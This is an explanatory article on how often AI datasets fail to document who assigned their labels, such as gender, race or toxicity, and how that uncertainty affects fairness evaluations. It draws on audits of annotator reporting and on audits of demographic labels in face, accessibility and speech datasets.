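# Who labelled the data: unknown labelling sources in AI datasets and what they do to fairness evaluations

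## Where labels come from and what it means for the source to be unknown

A label in an AI dataset is a value attached to an item or a person. It may mark a comment as toxic, a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, or the person in a photograph as a woman of about 40. Models learn from labels, testers check models against them, and researchers use them to sort items into groups. The labelling source is whoever or whatever assigned the label. For the photograph, it could be the woman herself, a stranger looking at her picture, a clerk, or a model. People who use a dataset often cannot find out what the source was. This matters a good deal in fairness research, because researchers test whether a system works equally well for different groups and so need labels that place people in groups.

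The face dataset *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) is a typical case. It contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 celebrities and public figures, and was made for training face recognition systems. The paper explains most of how the dataset was built. The initial list of names came from Freebase, a public knowledge base, and the photographs from Google Image Search. Human annotators removed names whose search results showed a mix of people. Two neural networks estimated head pose and apparent age, and "attribute information such as ethnicity and kinship" came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. *VGGFace2* also reports that the dataset is 59.3% male, but doesn't explain where the gender labels came from. Gender may have been among the attributes taken from DBpedia, since "such as" suggests the list is incomplete, but an annotator or a classifier could equally well have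 supplied it.

Later users of VGGFace2 face the same problem. ProgramComputer (2022) wrote a loading script for a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The script defines a text field called "gender" and a separate true-or-false field called "male", with no source for either. MIVIA, a laboratory at the University of Salerno that added age labels to the same pictures, puts the share of males at 62%. The two figures for this share may differ because one counts people and the other counts photographs, or because they rest on different labels. Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) report in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* that VGGFace2 is no longer publicly available, so anyone who wants to check must work from copies.

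A gender column like this one holds demographic labels, which place a person in a group such as a gender, race or age band. Target labels are the ones a model has to predict, such as "toxic" or "pneumonia". Gender can be both, since it is the target of a gender classifier. The two kinds of label can come from different sources within one study. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) uses FER+, a collection of small face images labelled for emotional expression. The images' original expression labels came from an automatic process that made systematic errors, and FER+ is a later relabelling of the same images. They had no gender labels, so the researchers used a model called FairFace to predict a gender from each face. FairFace was trained on 108,501 photographs that human annotators had labelled male or female. The study's expression and gender labels therefore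 came from different sources, and the people pictured supplied neither.

### The four labelling sources

A self-reported label comes from the person it describes, or from whoever wrote the text it describes. Volunteers who donate recordings to Common Voice, a speech dataset, choose their own gender label, but only from the options the dataset provides. *Beyond the Binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024), a review of speech research, notes that the 2021 English release offered only "female" and "male", while the early 2024 release added "transgender", "non-binary" and an option to decline. The "male" labels in the two releases are therefore answers to different questions, even though both are self-reported.

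A third-party label comes from someone other than the person described or the author. Anyone who labels data about others is an annotator, whether a crdworker, an expert, a student or the researcher. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard questionnaire about datasets, includes a worked example on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a much-used set of about 13,000 news-style photographs. According to that example, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, judged age, perceived gender and race for each image. Researchers have often labelled data alone. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), a survey of the field, describes them labelling gender by looking at the pictures, "either by themselves or with the help of others".

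The third possibility is an administrative record that an organisation already keeps for its own purposes, such as a hospital's registration file or an entry in a film database. For ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI*, a program collected date of birth and gender from the IMDb profiles of the 100,000 most popular actors. Using a record still leaves the question of who filled it in. The race in a hospital file may be the patient's own answer or a receptionist's judgement from the patient's appearance. Haffar and colleagues used lists on IMDb to choose 160 celebrities for each of four ethnic categories, so whoever compiled those lists first judged the celebrities' ethnicity.

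Finally, a model or a statistical rule can produce an inferred label. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 200 datasets from fairness research and identifies several text collections with inferred labels. One is Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies in which a rule infers gender from words such as "she". The paper notes that labelling by algorithm is itself classification, so one would expect an accuracy figure, but these labels rarely come with one.

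Each source occurs in every medium, for target labels as well as demographic ones:

| Labelling source | Images | Speech | Text | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A sitter gives her own age | A volunteer picks a gender when donating a recording | A writer marks his own post as a joke | A patient ticks a box for race |
| Third party | A crowdworker judges race from a face | A listener guesses a speaker's gender | An annotator marks a comment as toxic | A radiologist marks an X-ray as pneumonia |
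| Administrative record | A researcher copies gender from an actor's profile | A researcher copies sex from a speaker's identity document | A researcher takes an author's birth year from a library catalogue | A billing code supplies the diagnosis |
| Inference | A classifier assigns an apparent age | A classifier assigns gender from the voice | A rule assigns gender from the pronouns in a biography | A formula estimates race from surname and address |

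Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, use a similar scheme that omits the record: self-identification, ascription (their word for labelling by others) and inference. They describe trade-offs that explain why all three remain in use. Self-identification probably gives the most accurate labels but leaves many blanks, because people decline to answer. Ascription fills the blanks with less accurate values and costs too much for large datasets. Inference is cheap at any scale, so it is very common despite having the greatest risk of error.

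A stated source does not always fit one category, and it can leave readers unsure whose judgement the labels record. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes a dataset that takes "perceived gender" from preferred pronouns. "Perceived" suggests an onlooker's view, but a preferred pronoun is the person's own choice, perhaps as reported by a journalist or an encyclopedia editor.

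### What "unknown" covers

A label's source is unknown when the dataset's documentation does not give it. Documentation here means everything published to describe the dataset: its paper, any datasheet or data card, the repository page and the metadata. An unknown source is harder to notice than a missing label, because a column full of values looks complete even when their source is not given. Andrus and Villeneuve recall that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, and that state and local data collection frequently left it out. Anyone who opened those files could see the empty fields.

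How often the source of labels is unknown varies by field. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) found that most face databases with gender labels don't describe how the labels were assigned. It argues that this is partly because the makers treat gender and race as too obvious to need a description. Three quite different histories can lead to the same missing description, and they look alike to an outsider.

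Sometimes nobody recorded the source of a label. A hospital form may record a patient's race but not who entered it, or a researcher may label a few thousand faces by eye for one experiment and keep no notes. Writing to the dataset's creators will not help in these cases, and the only remedy is to label the data again. This produces new labels with a known source but does not show where the old ones came from.

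In other cases the creators know where the labels came from but have not published it. VGGFace2 is probably one of these, since the Oxford group must have had gender values to arrive at 59.3%. A dataset of family photographs from a 2017 competition is probably another. In a forum post headed *Gender information added to MID LUTs*, the organisers explain that they left gender out of the files by oversight, and they supply new files with an extra column. They do not mention where the column came from, but they could presumably have told anyone who asked. Asking works to some extent, since Fabris and colleagues contacted dataset creators and other knowledgeable people, and 79 of them sent feedback.

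The remaining possibility is that someone published the source, but it was lost as others copied, merged or relabelled the data. Labeled Faces in the Wild shows how easily this happens. The original release had faces and names but no group labels, and the crowdworkers' labels came later. Scheuerman and colleagues mention a separate set of gender labels by another team. Taner Danışman offers "manually corrected" gender labels for this and nine other datasets in a project on GitLab, a code-sharing site. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* drew a sample from Labeled Faces in the Wild and another face dataset, CelebA, and labelled the people again. Some faces therefore have gender labels from at least four sources. If a later paper mentions only "the gender labels of Labeled Faces in the Wild", readers can't tell which labels it used, even though all four teams may have described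 their work.

Fabris and colleagues use "sparsity" for this last condition, where the information exists but does not reach the people who need it, and reserve "opacity" for poor documentation of the dataset itself. Even careful researchers can get such details wrong. Scheuerman and colleagues credit the ethnicity information in VGGFace2 to Freebase, but Cao and colleagues cite Freebase only for the list of names and DBpedia for the attributes.

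### Raw data, agreement and correctness

A dataset's labels can come from a different source than its raw data. The VGGFace2 photographs came from Google Image Search, for example, but we cannot infer from this where the gender labels came from. In MORPH, a face database whose photographs come from public records, Scheuerman and colleagues recount that 33 people had race entries that differed from one photograph to the next. Researchers settled some cases by taking the most common entry and others by inspecting the pictures until they broadly agreed, and they put people they found hard to place under "Other". It would therefore be misleading to describe the race column as "from public records", since it mixes inherited entries with the researchers' own impressions.

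PubFig, a database of public figures, kept a label only when three crowdworkers all agreed on it, which left more than 125,000 labels. This agreement shows that the workers saw the same thing, but not that the person in the picture would agree with them. Suppose two annotators sort 100 recorded speakers into male and female and never disagree, but six of the speakers describe themselves as non-binary. The annotators agree with each other 100% of the time and with the speakers at most 94% of the time, and no statistic computed from the annotators' answers alone will reveal the difference. Discarding split votes also removes the labels for faces that people read in different ways.

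A known source does not make a label correct either. The first FER+ expression labels were known to come from an automatic process and were still systematically wrong, while a label of unknown source may be accurate. Danışman's corrections replace one judgement with another, and whether they are improvements depends on what the column should capture. Sanchez and colleagues hold that "the only way to know somebody's gender is to ask them", and that labels from listeners or classifiers should be called perceived gender. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* defends using appearance because an expression classifier has no information about identity beyond the face, so any bias it has must follow apparent gender. Both positions seem right for their own purposes. Third-party labels are a reasonable measure of how a system treats people who look like women to others, but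 a poor substitute for self-reports in measuring how it treats women. A reader who does not know the source cannot tell which of these the data can measure.

### Where the source enters a fairness evaluation

A fairness evaluation compares a system's errors or decisions across groups of people. Take a filter that flags toxic comments. The evaluator sorts the comments by the demographic label of their authors, runs the filter, checks its decisions against the target labels and works out an error rate for each group. Say the test set has 1,000 harmless comments by women and 1,000 by men, and the filter wrongly flags 80 of the first and 50 of the second. The error rates are 8% and 5%. The disparity, which is the difference between two groups on whatever measure the evaluator has chosen, is 3 percentage points. Writing *G* for the demographic label, *Y* for the target label and *Ŷ* for the filter's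 decision:

disparity = P(*Ŷ* = toxic | *Y* = harmless, *G* = woman) − P(*Ŷ* = toxic | *Y* = harmless, *G* = man)

Both *G* and *Y* are labels that a person or a program assigned. *G* sorts the authors into groups. If it came from the authors' own profiles, the 3-point gap is between people who call themselves women and people who call themselves men. If a program guessed it from usernames, the gap is between authors whose names the program classified as female and those whose names it classified as male, which may be a rather different division. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the result doesn't show which comparison the evaluator has made.

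A model's predictions are scored against *Y*. In the example, a comment counts as "harmless" if whoever labelled it judged it harmless, so a filter that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will score well. Fabris and colleagues make this point with COMPAS, a dataset about a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. Researchers would like to know who committed a new offence, but the data can only show who was arrested, so error rates computed from it, for any group, measure errors in predicting arrest.

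Some evaluations need no answer key. Comparing how often a bank approves loans to two groups requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, so an unknown source can enter only through *G*. In other evaluations, the two columns differ greatly in quality. Suppose someone used VGGFace2 to test whether a face recogniser makes more mistakes on women than on men. The answer key would be well documented, because Cao and colleagues describe stage by stage how they checked that each picture shows the person named, but the column that sorts those people into women and men would have no documented source.

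## Audits of what research papers say about their annotators

VGGFace2 alone can't show how often the source of labels is missing. Several teams have tried to measure this by reading many papers and recording what each one reports about the people who labelled its data. These audits deal mostly with target labels, so their results apply more to the labels a fairness evaluation uses to score predictions than to those it uses to group people. Other researchers have audited demographic labels.

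### Two audits by hand

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined papers in which researchers trained a classifier on Twitter posts. They sampled from 494 papers on the preprint server arXiv that had "twitter" or "tweet" and a machine-learning term in the title or abstract, and added a small random sample from Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed publications. Five students read the same papers each week without conferring, then met with the team leader to settle their disagreements. After 164 papers, the team rechecked every answer against revised definitions. All readers gave the same initial answer 67% of the time in the first round and 85% in the second.

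Of the 164 papers, 74 used new labels from human annotators. The authors did the labelling themselves in 22 of these, experts or professionals did it in 16, crowdworkers in 11, and somebody else in 7. The remaining 18 papers, or 24%, gave no information about who the annotators were. The readers were fairly generous in reaching this figure. They took a bare "we labeled" to mean that the authors did the work, and they counted students as experts if the paper mentioned a relevant skill, such as fluency in both languages of a set of mixed Hindi and English tweets. Only 41 of the 74 papers gave any number of annotators, 11 described some training, and none of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers mentioned pay.

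Geiger then led a second team that asked whether this was peculiar to Twitter research. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), they drew 200 papers at random from 25,883 machine-learning papers in Scopus, published between 2013 and 2018 in the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. The readers found new human labels in 45 of the 200. In 19 of those 45 (42%), they found nothing about who had assigned the labels. Authors had labelled the data in 10 papers, and other people, usually described as having some expertise, had done so in 11. In the other 5, the labels were self-reported, for example in surveys.

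The 2021 team also checked whether a human or a machine had assigned the labels in the 141 papers that presented a new classifier. In 39 of them (28%), the readers found no statement either way and had to assume from context that humans were involved. Many of these were medical papers that took diagnoses from patient records without mentioning that a clinician had made them. The readers counted a clinician's diagnosis as a human label, but if researchers had run a script over blood-pressure readings and marked everyone above a threshold as hypertensive, they counted the label as a machine's. A phrase like "labels from medical records" could describe either case.

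Both samples are small. If we treat each as a random draw, the 95% interval is about 16% to 35% around the 24% for Twitter papers, and about 29% to 57% around the 42% for cross-disciplinary papers. The intervals overlap, so the difference is weak evidence that Twitter researchers report more than others.

The 2021 figure also leaves out 58 of the 103 papers that relied on human labels, because those 58 only reused labels from earlier work and the readers did not ask who had made them. Geiger and colleagues reasoned that authors who reuse a dataset are less obliged to describe the labelling, since anyone can look it up in the cited paper. That works if the cited paper contains the answer and only one set of labels exists. Labeled Faces in the Wild does not meet the second condition, because it has gender labels from at least four sources.

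### A language model reads 1,603 papers

Reading by hand limits an audit to a few hundred papers, so Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do most of the reading for *Who Annotates in NLP?*. They covered papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, from 2018 to 2025 at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", "annotator" and "MTurk" returned 1,995 papers. Gemini-3.1-Pro received the full text of each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. It found usable descriptions of human annotation in 1,603 of them.

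This audit examines each annotation task separately. A task is one group of annotators applying one set of instructions to one body of data, and a paper can contain several. If crowdworkers write summaries and students then rate them, the form has two entries, because the authors may describe the crowdworkers carefully and the students hardly at all. The 1,603 papers contained 2,667 tasks.

To check the model, twelve researchers coded a separate set of 41 papers containing 72 tasks. At least two people coded each paper independently, and the group then settled their differences to produce a reference answer. The model matched the reference answers 79.9% of the time, while pairs of human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 for the model and 0.59 for the human pairs. The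 comparison slightly favours the model, because it was scored against answers already settled by discussion. It matched the individual coders' answers from before the discussion 74.8% of the time. The team had started with 61 papers and dropped those in which coders could not agree on the number of tasks or found more than three, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model handles the most complicated papers.

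The table below shows the share of tasks for which authors reported each item. The percentages for pay, education and the last five rows come from adding up Kunilovskaya and colleagues' counts for the years before and after 2022.

| Item | Share of 2,667 tasks |
|---|---|
| Recruitment (what kind of people the annotators were) | 90.4% |
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 55.9% |
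| Education | 39.9% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
| Age | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

The form counts annotators as identified if a paper describes them as crowdworkers (834 tasks), authors (251), a mixture (69) or "other" (1,256), which covers any other named group, such as students, colleagues or hired assistants. These categories are so broad that the top row, where under 10% of tasks have unidentified annotators, does not contradict the earlier audits. A paper that mentions only "crowdworkers" passes. Readers can learn from that word that third parties made the labels, but not which country the workers lived in or whether they spoke the language of the texts well.

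The expertise figure needs a larger correction. The form has an entry for tasks that need no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive, and the 1,061 tasks with this entry count as reported. Without them, authors described their annotators' expertise in 1,245 tasks, or 47% of the total and 78% of the tasks where expertise could have mattered. The education figure has a similar problem. The model had instructions to mark education as reported whenever the annotators were experts, on the grounds that calling someone an expert implies some check of their qualifications. That rule covers up to 855 of the 1,064 tasks in the education row.

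Even some of the low figures overstate how much papers report. Language proficiency counts as reported if a paper gives the annotators' ethnicity and it fits the language of the task. Country of residence counts if a paper mentions, for example, that the annotators teach at an American university. The rates for age and gender are more reliable, because the form required actual values and the model agreed with the reference answers on those fields 97% of the time. They agreed only 59% of the time on recruitment and 53% on expertise. Some of this disagreement doesn't affect the headline figures. Mistaking students for crowdworkers leaves the 90.4% unchanged, but mistaking "not reported" for crowdworkers raises it, and the agreement statistics count both errors the same way.

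Reporting improved between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. The share of tasks with no recruitment information fell from 13.1% to 8.3%, the share with available guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share with annotators' gender reported rose from 1.0% to 8.3%. However, a checklist that ACL venues introduced in 2022 had no clear effect. Crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%, while the "other" group grew from 32.2% to 53.1%. Researchers now more often choose annotators themselves, and readers can't learn anything about those people from a platform's name.

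### Scoring a description

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also reduce each task to a single number, which they call the Reportage Score. For a task *t*, let *A* be the set of items that the authors ought to report and *R* the items in *A* that they do report. Then

score(*t*) = |*R*| / |*A*|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The set *A* varies because some items make no sense for some tasks. Ten apply to every task: guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of annotators, number of items, pay, and whether the researchers filtered the labels afterwards. Others depend on the set-up. Agreement between annotators drops out if there was only one, for example, and the screening of crowdworkers drops out if there were none. Five personal attributes (age, gender, residence, origin and political orientation) enter only if the paper deals with subjective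 or social uses of language, such as hate speech or humour.

Suppose all a paper on toxic comments says about its labels is that a linguistics student, paid by the hour, labelled 2,000 comments. With a single annotator and no crowdwork, *A* consists of the ten general items and the five personal ones. The paper reports six of these: recruitment, expertise, education, the number of annotators, the number of items and pay. Its score is therefore 6/15, or 0.40. Now suppose the same student had marked the nouns and verbs in 2,000 sentences for a paper on grammar, which described the work in the same way. The personal items would no longer apply, so the score would be 6/10, or 0.60.

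Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that papers on social uses of language do not score higher overall than other papers, which they find troubling because an annotator's background matters most in such work. But those papers are also scored on five extra items that almost nobody reports, so they could describe their annotators somewhat better than other papers and still score no higher. The rates for individual items are more informative. Authors in this area report recruitment and native-speaker status slightly more often than others do, but they leave out expertise more often, and they report native-speaker status for fewer than 35% of tasks.

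The score also gives every item the same weight. The toxic-comment paper could also have scored 0.40 if it had included its guidelines but left out who did the labelling. That version would be far less useful to anyone trying to find the labelling source.

Comparing papers by the purpose of their labels is more reliable. Researchers most often collect human judgements to build a dataset or to rate a model's output, for instance by asking people which of two translations reads better. Authors who built datasets scored higher than those who collected ratings of model output in every year of the period. The team also used regressions to predict whether authors report at least one quality-control step (training, filtering, a way of settling disagreements, or an agreement statistic), and whether they report recruitment and pay. In both cases the purpose of the labels mattered much more than the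 year of publication. This is probably because a dataset is the main product of the paper that introduces it, whereas a round of human ratings often takes up a paragraph near the end of a paper about something else. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that some of these unnamed raters may be the authors themselves. Readers would have good reason to want to know if the people who built a system also judged its output.

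### Narrower audits

Earlier research has linked annotators' demographics and political attitudes to what they judge offensive or sexist, so their backgrounds matter a good deal in hate speech datasets. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text in 36 languages. They took most from a catalogue that researchers in the field maintain and found newer ones through Google Scholar. For 78 datasets (58%), the creators reported no demographic information about the annotators. For the rest, they most often reported age and gender (33 datasets each), followed by language (32). Education was reported for only 18 datasets and political leanings for 3.

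Some of these datasets do not have annotators in the usual sense. Nearly all of the largest ones, with millions of comments each, consist of everything posted on a site and the site's own moderation decisions. Their labels are administrative records of decisions that moderators presumably made under the site's rules. For these datasets, it is more useful to know what the rules were and whether a person or a program applied them than to know the annotators' average age.

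Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, reviewed 421 studies that apply language processing to students' written comments about their teachers. They found an annotation procedure described in 241 studies (57%) and the level of agreement between annotators reported in 54 (13%). These rates look worse than they are because the 421 studies include some that count keywords or group comments by topic, which may have needed no labelled data. A study could also count as describing its procedure if it explained that comments were sorted into positive, negative and neutral, without mentioning who sorted them.

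*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined the papers, dataset cards and repositories of 16 widely used datasets. Eleven were text benchmarks, which researchers use to test and compare AI models, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people into common misconceptions). The other five were collections of images with captions. Two people scored each dataset from 0 to 2 on several criteria. For annotator visibility, a dataset received 1 point if its documentation contained an explicit statement about the annotators and 2 points if it offered something a reader could inspect, such as a data field recording the annotators' attributes. Nine datasets received 1 point, seven received 0, and none received 2.

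All 16 resources received full marks for documenting where their content came from, whether exams, Wikipedia, Reddit or the wider web. VGGFace2 has the same imbalance. A score of 0 can be harmless for the caption collections, however, because their captions came from the web with the images, so there may have been no annotators to describe. Nayeem and Rafiei give credit for stating that no human annotation took place, but a creator who scraped the captions might not think to say so.

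### Why the shares differ

Put side by side, the audits seem to disagree about how bad the problem is:

| Audit | Unit and number | What counted as disclosure | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | 74 Twitter papers with new human labels | Any indication of who labelled | 24% |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | 45 papers across disciplines with new human labels | Any indication of who labelled | 42% |
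| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 annotation tasks in NLP papers | A broad group, such as "crowdworkers" | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 135 hate-speech datasets | Any demographic attribute of the annotators | 58% |
| Eicher and da Silva | 421 studies of student comments | A described annotation procedure | 43% |
| Nayeem and Rafiei | 16 benchmarks and caption collections | Any explicit statement about annotators | 44% |

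Much of the spread comes from the third column. A paper containing the words "three crowdworkers labelled each post" would pass the tests in the first three rows and fail the test for hate-speech datasets. The auditors also required different amounts of proof. Geiger's teams accepted "we labeled" as a reference to the authors. Eicher and da Silva used two language models to read each study and a third to decide where the two disagreed. They accepted a positive answer from the third only if it included a verbatim passage from the study. This rule changed 347 of the 1,545 disputed answers across all their questions from positive to negative.

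The audits in the first three rows measured almost the same thing, so their results must differ for other reasons. Time explains some of the gap, but even among NLP tasks from 2018–2021, only 13% lacked recruitment information. Differences between fields may explain more, because papers published by ACL had the highest average score for information about labelling in the 2020 audit of Twitter papers, and the 2026 audit covers only ACL venues.

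The search terms probably matter too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for words about annotation, and authors who mention annotation there are likely to describe it in the text. Several of the terms, such as "MTurk", "crowdsourcing" and "student worker", indicate how annotators were recruited, so a paper that matched one of them had often reported this in its title or abstract. Geiger's teams searched by method and topic instead, so their samples could include papers in which labelling was a minor part of the work. To test for this bias, Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18, in no consistent direction. They still warn that their absolute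 rates may be too favourable.

An audit's results also depend on whether it counts papers, tasks or datasets. If a paper describes the annotators of its new dataset but not the people who rated its model's output, an audit of papers might count it as a success, while an audit of tasks would record one success and one failure. Audits of datasets count each dataset once, however many people use it. If one dataset in ten doesn't name its annotators, but half of all papers use that dataset, the source is missing for 10% of datasets and 50% of papers. None of the six audits weights its results by use. The percentage of papers would be more relevant to fairness evaluations, because researchers tend to test systems on a small number of popular datasets.

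### Disclosure, practice and error

These audits measure reasonably well what an outsider can learn from the published documentation. Geiger's teams found that most disagreements between readers arose because one had spotted a detail the others had missed. So if several people search a paper and none finds a mention of the annotators, there very probably isn't one.

Missing information about annotators does not mean that the researchers were careless. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly decline to treat missing information as a sign that a step did not happen. Geiger and colleagues found, for example, that some authors who classified land use from aerial photographs explained in excellent detail which established classification scheme they had followed, but not who had applied it to the photographs. The annotators may have been trained surveyors or first-year students, and the authors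 would know which. Auditors could ask them, but all six teams worked from published documents.

A paper's statements about its annotators may also be untrue or empty. Geiger's first team accepted every claim of expertise without verifying it and did not check whether links to datasets worked. None of the auditors relabelled any of the data, so we can't tell from their results whether the original labels were right.

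Kunilovskaya and colleagues hold up a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues, on online attacks in social media data from Singapore, as a model of good reporting. Haber and colleagues recruited 14 annotators through the freelance platform Upwork, trained them, and asked them about themselves. Ten were women and four were men, and all were under 40. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one preferred not to answer, and all of them lived mainly in their own countries. These details let readers see that at least 13 of the 14 people who decided what counts as an attack in Singapore were neither from there nor living there. Whether this distorted the labels is harder to judge. Three annotators read each of the 15,000 comments, and all three agreed on the basic question of whether a comment was an attack for only 49.4% of them.

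## Audits of demographic labels and of who appears to be missing

The audits in the previous section were about who labelled the data. Auditors of demographic labels usually want to know how many people from particular groups a dataset includes, such as women, older people or non-binary people. They have to rely on the dataset's own gender, age and race columns, so their counts are only as accurate as those labels.

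### Fairness research up to 2021

The survey by Fabris and colleagues gives the broadest picture of where fairness researchers got demographic labels, though it is now a historical one. They searched seven conferences and a set of workshops for titles containing strings such as "fair", "bias" or "parity". This gave them 558 articles from between 2014 and June 2021, which used 226 datasets. They sorted the ways of obtaining demographic labels into six classes:

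| How the creators got the labels | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-report | Adult (a US census survey), MovieLens (film ratings), Bing US Queries (web searches) |
| Expert annotators | Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (photographs of politicians) |
| Non-expert annotators | CelebA, Diversity in Faces, Occupations in Google Images |
| A machine-learning model | Racial Faces in the Wild, BUPT Faces, UTK Face |
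| A model together with annotators | FairFace, Open Images |
| A rule or a knowledge base | Bias in Bios, RtGender (online comments), TwitterAAE (tweets labelled by dialect) |

The self-reported labels came from people who had registered for a service or answered a survey, so the dataset creators had planned to collect them from the start. In the other classes, somebody usually added the labels to data that had none. The boundaries between classes are loose. FairFace, for example, also appears among the datasets labelled by non-experts.

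Fabris and colleagues give only examples of each class, so we can't tell how common each was, and they have no class for labels of unknown source. They do report how often datasets were used, and nine appeared in ten or more articles. Three of these are among their examples of self-report: Adult (118 articles), Law School (17) and MovieLens (14). Annotators labelled a fourth, CelebA (16). The classification doesn't mention the other five, which include COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). That doesn't mean their sources are unknown, but many researchers have used German Credit's sex column even though sex cannot be reliably recovered from the data.

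The survey found that creators of face datasets typically describe the labelling, but in very few words. Multi-task Facial Landmark is a set of 10,000 outdoor photographs, and its creators wrote only that the labels were "labeled manually". This rules out labelling by a model but doesn't identify who labelled the pictures or what categories they could choose from.

The survey also found no dataset in which people had described themselves in their own words. Bing users had to choose between two genders when they registered, so Bing US Queries either misrepresents non-binary users or leaves them out. Climate Assembly UK, a dataset about a citizens' assembly, had more than two gender categories, but researchers combined it with a dataset that had only two and dropped everyone outside those two.

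### Accessibility datasets

Later audits are narrower in scope but examine each dataset more closely. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers 190 datasets collected from disabled people and older adults between 1984 and 2021. They include recordings of people with speech impairments, videos of Deaf signers and photographs taken by blind people. Three annotators read the papers, web pages and data files, and at least two of them checked each dataset.

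The team found gender information for 103 datasets (54%), age for 89 (47%), education for 23 (12%) and race for only 9 (5%). For 71 datasets (37%), they found none of these. They also tried to record whether each label was self-reported or inferred, but usually could not. They write that "few" datasets came with an explicit statement that the information was self-reported, but give no number. Creators disclosed even more rarely that labels were inferred, and did so for age in only three datasets. None of the nine datasets with race information had a stated source for it. One spreadsheet had a "1" in the race column for every participant, with no explanation of what it meant.

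Kamikubo and colleagues left labels out of their totals when a dataset's creators said they had inferred them. These included ages and genders that a Bing classifier had assigned to search-engine users, and genders that researchers had judged from sign-language videos on YouTube and the signers' social media. The team reasonably argued that such guesses can be wrong, but their rule removes only the guesses that creators disclosed, so undisclosed guesses remain in the totals.

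Only one of the 103 datasets with gender information had a category besides male and female. Kamikubo and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions from this because they could not tell whether contributors had reported their own gender or researchers had assigned it. Contributors who did report their own may have had only two options.

Some of their other findings are more reliable. In datasets from autistic people, women and girls made up 33% of contributors on average. If the true share were 50%, annotators could only have produced that figure by labelling about a third of the women and girls as male and no men or boys as female. It is much more likely that the datasets contain fewer women and girls, especially since doctors diagnose autism in about four times as many males as females. An unknown labelling source therefore casts only limited doubt on a large gap between two large groups,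 but the same labelling process could leave a group that makes up 1% of contributors out of the recorded data entirely.

### Six speech datasets

In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English speech datasets that researchers have used, or are likely to use, to compare how well speech technology works for different speakers. For each dataset, they checked whether speakers had provided their own gender labels, which options they had, and how many had a label other than male or female. They also recorded who made the dataset, how the creators recruited speakers, whether they disclosed an ethics review, and who may use the data. "Queer" in the title means LGBTQIA+, but the researchers could only measure gender identity, because speech datasets don't usually record sexual orientation.

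| Dataset | Speakers | Recruitment | Gender labels, according to the audit | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations V2 | about 5,567 | Paid | Five categories | 1.44% |
| Edinburgh Accents (EdAcc) | 122 | Crowdsourced | Speaker's own words | 0.82% |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Crowdsourced | Four categories | 0 |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Paid | Male or female | 0 |
| English Dialects | 120 | Crowdsourced, partly through Google staff | Male or female | 0 |
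| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Volunteers | Male or female | 0 |

The percentages correspond to about 80 queer speakers in Casual Conversations V2 and one in EdAcc, so any error rate for queer speakers in EdAcc would be that one person's. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that none of the six datasets has enough queer speakers to measure disparity reliably.

The size of a dataset made little difference to how many queer speakers the audit counted. Common Voice has 778 times as many speakers as EdAcc and is open to anyone with a microphone and an internet connection, yet the audit counted more queer speakers in EdAcc. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to identify themselves openly because it exposes them to discrimination and surveillance, and because voices are hard to anonymise. They compared the six datasets with two small ones for which queer researchers recruited speakers through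 word of mouth and social media. All 14 speakers in one of these, the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus, identify outside the gender binary. Its lead researcher meets anyone who wants the recordings before releasing them. In the other, A Palette of Transmasculine Voices, the audit counted 45% of the 20 speakers as queer.

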